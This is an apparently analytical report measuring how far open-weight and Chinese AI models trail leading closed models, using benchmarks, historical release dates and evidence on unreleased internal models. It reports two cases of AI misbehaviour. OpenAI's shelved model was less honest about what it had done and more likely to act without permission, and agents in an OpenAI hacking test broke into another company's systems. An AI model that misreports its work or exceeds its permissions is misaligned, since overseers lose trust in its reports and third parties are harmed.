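| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
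| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics, three sets | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance.

V4 Pro matches or nearly matches Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks and trails it by 14 to 17 points on the other three, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. PortBench is also secret, as is part of ARC-AGI-2, which makes it hard to train a model for their specific questions.

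CAISI found a similar difference two months later. Zhipu placed the coding ability of its new GLM-5.2 between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

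Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that V4 Pro's low rating comes mostly from its poor results on three benchmarks, each of which is open to question. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the overall score from those. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

When every model gets over 90 percent in mathematics, the differences between their ratings have to come mostly from harder tests, so the influence of these three benchmarks isn't a flaw in itself. The doubts about the individual tests, especially the hacking score, are more serious, because a rating that depends mostly on three results can change a lot if one of them is wrong.

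Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in simple, standard set-ups. CAISI gives every model the same basic tools and a fixed budget of tokens, but programmers use models inside products such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to work with. The set-up can affect scores a good deal; CAISI notes that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu supplied. But better set-ups would help closed models too, so it isn't clear whether they would shorten or lengthen the measured lag. Brand thinks the true gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

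CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro is consistent with Epoch AI's September data, which put the model at 149.2, almost level with GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's average lag is shorter partly because V4 Pro wasn't the best open-weight model on its index. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher. On the same day and scale, the lag for one developer's model can't be shorter than the lag for the best model from all followers.

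### Public and private tests

An analysis of 17 benchmarks compares nine that are public with eight whose tasks the testers keep at least partly secret. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. By 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

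The likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for a public test. Some of its questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. The score then rises by more than the model's general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but the analysts suspect they care less about benchmark scores because they have more business customers to learn from. The analysts therefore expect the lag in real work to be even longer.

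Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on third-party servers, where a faulty installation can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to material from one of the private mathematics benchmarks. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category are private, so the subject may explain some of the difference between private and public results.

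CAISI's results make faulty servers a less convincing explanation. CAISI ran V4 Pro's weights on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, but the model still did badly on the tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported.

The measured lag can depend as much on the length of the task as on its secrecy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because the institute has few simulations of this kind.

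*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that any single figure hides such differences. Followers can keep up wherever they can build or buy practice tasks that resemble the test, as in coding. Lambert expects them to struggle in accounting, law and health care, where the data they need are more private, but says there is little evidence so far.

Estimates of the lag can vary widely even for one model, as they do for Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a set of coding and agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues compiled, K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, which would mean no lag, though they still prefer Fable for their own work. On Epoch AI's scores, K3 was between four and five months behind by the strict rule. *On Kimi K3*, a review that relies on judgment as well as tests, puts the lag at four months or more, most likely six.

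### A gap of 2.7 percent

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives a lead that sounds much smaller, with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The figure comes from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The Next Web (2026) gives the two ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0.

The percentage means little because Arena's zero point is as arbitrary as the ECI's. Every model starts with a rating of 1,000. If models started at zero instead, the same votes would give ratings of 503 and 464, a gap of 8.4 percent. If they started at 10,000, the gap would be 0.4 percent.

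Only the difference of 39 points matters, and it converts directly into votes:

expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Opus 4.6 should therefore win about 56 percent of its contests with Dola-Seed. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points and would have won about 85 percent of their contests.

The two models are close on Arena, but Arena measures which answers people prefer. Many of the questions people ask there are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose on style. On CAISI's harder tasks, where only a correct result counts, Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 199 points. Both gaps are measured in points, not time. Converting the 39-point Arena gap into months would require finding out when an American model first reached 1,464.

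### The day of the measurement

The lag also depends on the date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as another item response theory estimate.

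Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, because it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag had grown by one day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared.

A lag measured on release day is thus the shortest that a model will ever have. If each new open-weight model is the best so far, and they arrive at regular intervals, then

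average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

Epoch AI's daily average includes the waiting time between releases, while figures for a single new model leave it out. If a new model arrives every four months and is two months behind on its first day, the lag grows from two months to six before the next release and averages four.

Even the release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Raschka counts to the day the weights are released, which puts K3 95 days behind. A measure of what Moonshot could build would count to 16 July and give a shorter lag.

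The measured lag also depends on which followers are counted. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. A buyer that refuses to use Chinese models therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these lags look backward. They give the age of the closed model that a follower matches today, but not the time the follower will need to match today's best model. The backward-looking lag depends on the leader's past pace, but the time still needed depends on the follower's future pace:

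time to match today's best = gap ÷ follower's future pace

With Epoch AI's gap of 8 points, a follower will need 6.4 months to reach the leader's present level if it gains 15 points a year, as the leader has. It will need 9.6 months at 10 points a year and 4.8 months at 20.

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 93-day lag measures only how long ago Anthropic passed 337. The time open-weight developers will take to reach 368 depends on what they do next.

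One way to answer the forward-looking question is to count the months from a closed model's release until a follower catches up. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. CAISI also paired GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using different tests, so the six-month figure seems fairly reliable. But it applies to a closed model from December 2025, and the lag for a model released today can't be measured this way until a follower matches it.

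Backward-looking estimates are therefore least informative just after the leader makes a large jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. The open-weight models UK AISI tested matched only earlier closed models, so its estimated lag of four to seven months does not cover these advances. UK AISI warned against using that estimate to predict when open models would repeat them. Three months after the jump, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 still significantly below the most recent frontier models.

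## The lag since 2020

Since 2020 the lag has varied by far more than the errors in any one measurement. Followers needed almost two years to copy OpenAI's GPT-3, but only about four months to match the company's first reasoning model.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread. DeepMind, then Google's sister company in London, had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. It delayed its paper on Gopher by about nine months, so the lag would have looked much longer to outsiders at the time.

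Meta produced the first successful copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. It was about as good as GPT-3, and Meta gave researchers the weights on request. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded. In August 2022 Tsinghua University and Zhipu announced GLM-130B, which Cottier judged probably better than GPT-3.

According to Cottier, compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Data cost far less, and most of the methods were public. Waiting also made it cheaper to train such a model. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. With experiments and failed attempts included, the cost fell from $49 million to $6 million.

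DeepMind and Google already had enough chips, data and engineers in 2020. Cottier thinks they were slow to see how useful models like GPT-3 would be and how predictably they would improve with size. Because few developers tried to match GPT-3 at first, the 23-month lag is weak evidence of how fast a determined follower could have moved, and it overstates how much later followers improved. News of what GPT-3 could do sped up its rivals more than anything else. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

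### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and this time other developers wanted to match it. Even so, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024.

Chinese developers took 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, the longest lag in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, was clearly better than GPT-4 but came 16 months after it.

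The frontier had hardly moved in the meantime, so followers that reached GPT-4's level were also close to the leader. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, was about as good as GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scores. It came out more than a year after GPT-4 but was only 3 points behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at that point.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was better than the four-month-old preview but scored about 3 points below the full o1. Because R1 appeared only a month after the full o1, DeepSeek looked closer to the leader than it was. Alibaba had a model above the full o1 by July 2025, seven months after the full o1's release.

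R1 also had less effect on paid work than on the news. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis claim that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, but that people do use the open models of mid-2026 for such work.

OpenAI's next two leading models stayed ahead slightly longer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 after nine months, in January 2026, although DeepSeek had come within half a point of o3 in December. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 after eight months, in April 2026.

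### Coding agents

By then developers were competing on agents that can work on software for hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about six months behind on CAISI's tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* that it had "all but erased" the American lead.

Moonshot's own results made this look plausible. On the 35 benchmarks the company reported, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) objected that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic tasks, while none tested hacking and few tested mathematics. Using a wider set of results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier.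 The same method showed a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks.

Moonshot got closer still with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October and released as an open-weight model in November. Moonshot kept K3's size but added much more reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

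By 4 December K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened because American developers had released better models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

### Cycles without a steady trend

The table shows how long followers took to match or pass a leading model. The GPT-3 rows use Cottier's dates, and most of the others are based on Epoch AI's scores. Epoch AI hasn't scored every model, so an unscored follower could have caught up sooner than the table shows.

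| Leading model | Released | Model that matched or passed it | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2020 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | first Chinese model | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4 |
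| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 8 |

Chinese developers clearly got faster at passing the leading models after GPT-4. Since then, they have taken between seven and nine months to pass each one except o1-preview, which OpenAI itself replaced within three months. If followers were steadily catching up, they should have passed Gemini 3 Pro in less time than o1, but they didn't.

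Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries supports the same conclusion. The Chinese lag averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025, when the series ends, and ranged from four to 14. Epoch AI's scores from the summer of 2026 allow a rough update, with the lag measured from the day an American model first outscored the best Chinese one. By this measure, the lag was 4.6 months when Zhipu released GLM-5.1 in April, grew to nearly eight months just before K3's release, and then fell to about five. Small differences in score affect these figures. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored a quarter of a point below Gemini 3 Pro, which added three weeks to the lag before K3.

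The average lag for open-weight models hasn't fallen either. Epoch AI put it at three months, or 7 points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. That increase is too small to show that the gap is widening.

The capability gap is weaker evidence that followers are catching up. The next table compares the best American and Chinese models that Epoch AI had scored as of five dates. The scores come from several versions of the index, which can differ by a point or two, and K3's score is a preliminary figure from scaling01.

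| Date | Leading model | Best Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o, 128 | Qwen2-72B, 125 | 3 |
| January 2025 | o1, 143 | R1, 139 | 3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 | 8 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153 | 8 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 | Kimi K3, 156 | 6 |

Between June 2024 and June 2026 the lag in time roughly halved, but the gap in ability more than doubled because the frontier sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At the faster pace, a seven-month lag is a larger gap in ability than a 14-month lag used to be.

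Cloutier and colleagues see more progress by followers. They found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next, across the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era they chose a few benchmarks that developers cared about at the time. They ran most of the tests themselves, on the kind of hardware and software in use when each model came out.

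The choice of models and benchmarks is the weak point, and Cloutier and colleagues admit it is partly subjective. They kept Humanity's Last Exam, despite its well-known faults, because no similar test could replace it. The choice of models matters even more. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, an early coding agent, after 4.8 months. If the lag in the reasoning era is measured to the point when R1 matched o1-preview, it was also about four months, and the halving disappears. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the first closed model of the latest era also makes that era's lag shorter, since GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2.

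Even if the halving is real, it can't continue for long. Another halving would cut the lag from 4.8 months to 2.4, which is less than a large training run takes, so followers would have to start building a comparable model before the leader released its own.

Some evidence also suggests that the leader's advantage is growing. In July 2026 scaling01 fitted straight lines to each developer's ECI scores and found Anthropic gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. At those rates Anthropic's lead over Zhipu would grow by 9 points a year. But Anthropic's figure depends heavily on Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate from Anthropic's own version of the index. Without that model, Anthropic gains 18 points a year, only 2 more than Zhipu. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01's lines instead show Chinese models overtaking American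 ones in 2027.

Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because the record since 2023 fits a cycle better. The gap widens when a leader makes an advance and narrows as followers copy it. The lag has stayed within months, with no steady trend in either direction.

### Hacking and other skills

A follower can be at a different point in this cycle for each skill. At its release, Moonshot's K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips and beat it at designing web pages. But K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test, in which models answered questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

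The lag is documented in most detail for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AISI reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It based the newer range on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks, but in a long simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

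Followers may partly make up for lower ability with lower prices. The institute calculated that one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, rather than getting stuck at the same step every time.

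In October Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using different tests from the institute's and the newer GLM-5.3. The methods differ too much for the two results to show that the lag grew over the summer, but they give no sign that the narrowing the institute found continued.

K3's results show how much a jump by the leader can matter. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 the same 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

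The difference was larger in a test that asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. Because the test gives credit for partial progress, K3 still scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. Moonshot had moved well ahead of Zhipu only a month after GLM-5.2 came out, but it had not reached the level that American developers jumped to in April.

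With K3.1 Pro, part of the lag in hacking became deliberate. Maier reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. A low score on such a test may no longer show what a Chinese developer could do if it wanted to, and it may not even show what the published model could do after more training.

### Turnover at the top

Leads among American companies have become much shorter than the American lead over China. GPT-4 was the top model for a year, and the next longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that a typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures seem to include cases where a company replaced its own model, as OpenAI did with o3-pro, so companies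 held the lead for somewhat longer than their models did.

Some changes in the lead came only from revised scores. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. Epoch AI's later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points, although neither model had changed.

Other developers dropped out of the leading group. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was only 2 points behind the frontier in July 2024. Nine months later its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 7 points below o1, which was already four months old. The French company Mistral was 6 points behind o1-preview in November 2024 and 10 points behind o3 the following May. xAI matched o3 in July 2025, but in April 2026 its Grok 4.3 was 9 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

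Developers that fall behind can recover. Meta returned in April 2026 with Muse Spark, 3 points from the top, and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, recovered much of its lost ground that summer. Both had rich owners who could pay for chips, staff and, in SpaceX's case, another company's data. Google's position has been less steady than one would expect given its resources. It held first place in February 2026, but by July scaling01 placed it behind the best Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis's index.

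### Catching up where they lag

A larger data set suggests that developers improve fastest in the areas where they trail their rivals most. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The ratings covered eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, they compared how far each trailed its best rival in a category with how much its next model improved there.

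A developer that was 10 points further behind improved by 4.8 points more, after allowing for its usual rate of progress in that category and everyone's progress that quarter. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers. It was strongest among weaker models but also appeared among strong ones. A rating that is low by chance will tend to rise next time, but Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone couldn't explain the pattern.

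This is erosion in that k is negative, but the gap won't necessarily vanish. Suppose the leader gains 30 points between releases, while a follower gains 20 points plus 48 percent of the gap. The gap then settles at about 21 points, where the 48 percent adds about 10 points to the follower's gain and so matches the leader's 30. A follower can therefore gain more the further behind it is and still stay behind for years.

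The frontier became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The score gap between Arena's leading model and the 10th fell by 53 percent, the gap to the 20th by 61 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't only due to companies releasing more versions of the same model. The leader would win about 64 percent of votes against a model 100 points behind. Arena probably exaggerates the convergence, because many of its questions are easy.

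The models still have different strengths despite the crowding. In about 28 percent of developer-category pairs, the developer showed the same relative strength or weakness in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, was always weak in the English category relative to its overall rating, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, was always relatively strong in creative writing. Overall specialisation grew at first and then declined.

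Customers also spread their use across more developers. Raman and colleagues measured the effective number of model developers on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to models from many companies. This number is ten if ten developers have equal shares of the traffic, but about 1.2 if one has 90 percent and nine others split the rest equally. It rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader still received 70 percent of the traffic, so a developer had to stay fairly close to the leader to win much of it. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, which makes them a poor guide to large companies that are tied to one supplier.

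## What released models do not show

Most of the lags in the last two sections are between models that anyone can use. Outsiders often can't use a developer's best model yet, so a follower that seems four months behind may be further back.

### From internal use to release

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use their most advanced AI systems internally before releasing them, and might never release some. They call it internal deployment when only the developing organisation can use a system. Little was publicly known about internal deployment at the time, but several dates for it became public in 2026.

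The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The public got nothing comparable until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and published *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That was 105 days after the first internal use, though this figure probably overstates the delay a little because Fable 5 was a later model than the one staff had used in February.

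OpenAI's delay with GPT-6 Astra was shorter. OpenAI had tested the model's hacking skills by 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, so it had a working version at least 27 days before release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" at the launch (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

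When the release of GPT‑6 Astra advanced the public frontier on 3 September, OpenAI had already been training a better internal model since 28 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the new model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 5 September, agents running on it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years and concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

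OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that development has to be safe inside the company as well as for customers (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). A model that misreports its own work is also hard to use for research, so a shelved model may add less to a lead than one would expect from its test scores.

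Delaying training shortens a developer's lead, unlike delaying a release, which hides the lead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into another company's systems.

A developer can also release a model while holding back some of its skills. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but when a Fable user asks about certain topics, such as hacking, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. A test of Fable's hacking skills may therefore be measuring Opus. In other work the two models differ very little. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a set of scientific research tasks and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. Public tests are thus a fair guide to the leader's released models in coding or office work,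 but a poor one in hacking and biology, where Anthropic still gives full access only to vetted organisations.

### Adding the hidden months

The lag between releases leaves out the time that each developer had its model to itself:

real lag = public lag + time the leader holds back − time the follower holds back

Suppose a leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its released one. A follower matches the released model four months after it came out and releases its own model immediately. The follower therefore reached that level seven months after the leader did. The next table keeps the public lag at four months and changes how long each side waits before releasing a model.

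| Leader holds back | Follower holds back | Real lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 0 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |

The 2026 cases suggest that three months is towards the high end of how long a leader keeps its best model from the public. OpenAI held Astra back for about one month, perhaps more, and Anthropic took at most three and a half months to give the public a model of Mythos's class. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, each month of delay before public release adds a little over one point to the capability gap.

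Followers also hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Moonshot had presumably been testing Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before offering it to customers, and it published the weights 12 days after that. A follower usually has less reason than a leader to wait, because its model attracts the most attention while it is close to the frontier. But Moonshot also took time to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and other followers may need longer for such work as their models become more dangerous.

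### What outsiders would need to know

Calculating the real lag requires the date each developer's staff first had a model at a given level, and scores from the same tests to show that the levels matched. Epoch AI can only warn that unreleased models may make its estimate too low. Developers sometimes publish such a date afterwards, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can work out parts of a past lag but not the current one.

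Even a developer might struggle to name a single date. OpenAI kept training its internal model during the Navier–Stokes effort and switched its agents to a newer version partway through. A useful record would need test scores from regular intervals, including scores for models that are never released.

Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose their internal use of AI voluntarily, sporadically and by different measures. They want a US government centre to set a common standard for reporting how much research companies hand over to AI agents. The same reports could include the date staff first used each model and the model's scores. But they would provide only the American data for a comparison with Chinese companies, since the United States can't easily make Moonshot or DeepSeek report the same information.

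### Equal models, unequal numbers

A follower with an equally good model still gets far less done if the leader can run a hundred times as many copies. Benchmarks measure how well one model does a task, not how many copies its owner can run.

OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes 88 hours after the first of them started, with about 10,000 working at once. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours. With only 100 agents, the same amount of work would take about a year, and by then the leader would have moved on to better models.

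Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. A follower with the same model and only 100 agents could have solved the Euler problem just as quickly, but might not have been able to solve Navier–Stokes. The comparison is rough, because many of the 10,000 agents must have repeated each other's work or followed ideas that failed. A small team with a good plan might need much less than a year.

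Money was not the main obstacle, since any serious AI company could pay for such an effort once. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

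Few organizations could run hundreds of efforts of this size at once. OpenAI could run about 280 if it can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate. A rival with a hundredth of that capacity could run two. Both figures assume that the internal model needs no more compute than a public one and that none of the capacity serves customers, so the real numbers are lower.

The leader can also make more wrong guesses and still succeed. OpenAI started agents on every open problem on the Millennium Prize list of famous mathematics questions, and on several others. It decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising only after the Euler result came in, and then moved agents over from the other problems. A smaller developer would have had to pick the right problem at the start.

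The same applies to work on AI itself. Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. A follower with a hundredth as many would have 300. But by Davidson and Houlden's middle values, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make software progress only about four times as fast if both sides had the same compute for experiments.

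### Findings that stay secret

A leader can also keep its models' discoveries secret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the "exact discovery timelines". They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers don't share the weaknesses.

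A secret like this can outlast the lead in models that produced it. A follower that builds an equally good model next summer will still have to think of looking for the weaknesses, devote compute to the search and find them. The leader's advantage lasts until someone else does so or the systems that depend on the old cryptography have moved off it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

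Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic published these harmless attacks and withheld the ones that matter, as a responsible company should. But as a result, the public record most understates what the leaders can do where a discovery would be useful as a weapon.

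Outsiders also don't know when each model found the weaknesses. If they did, they could tell roughly how early each company had a model that good and which of the two was ahead.

### How hidden leads leak out

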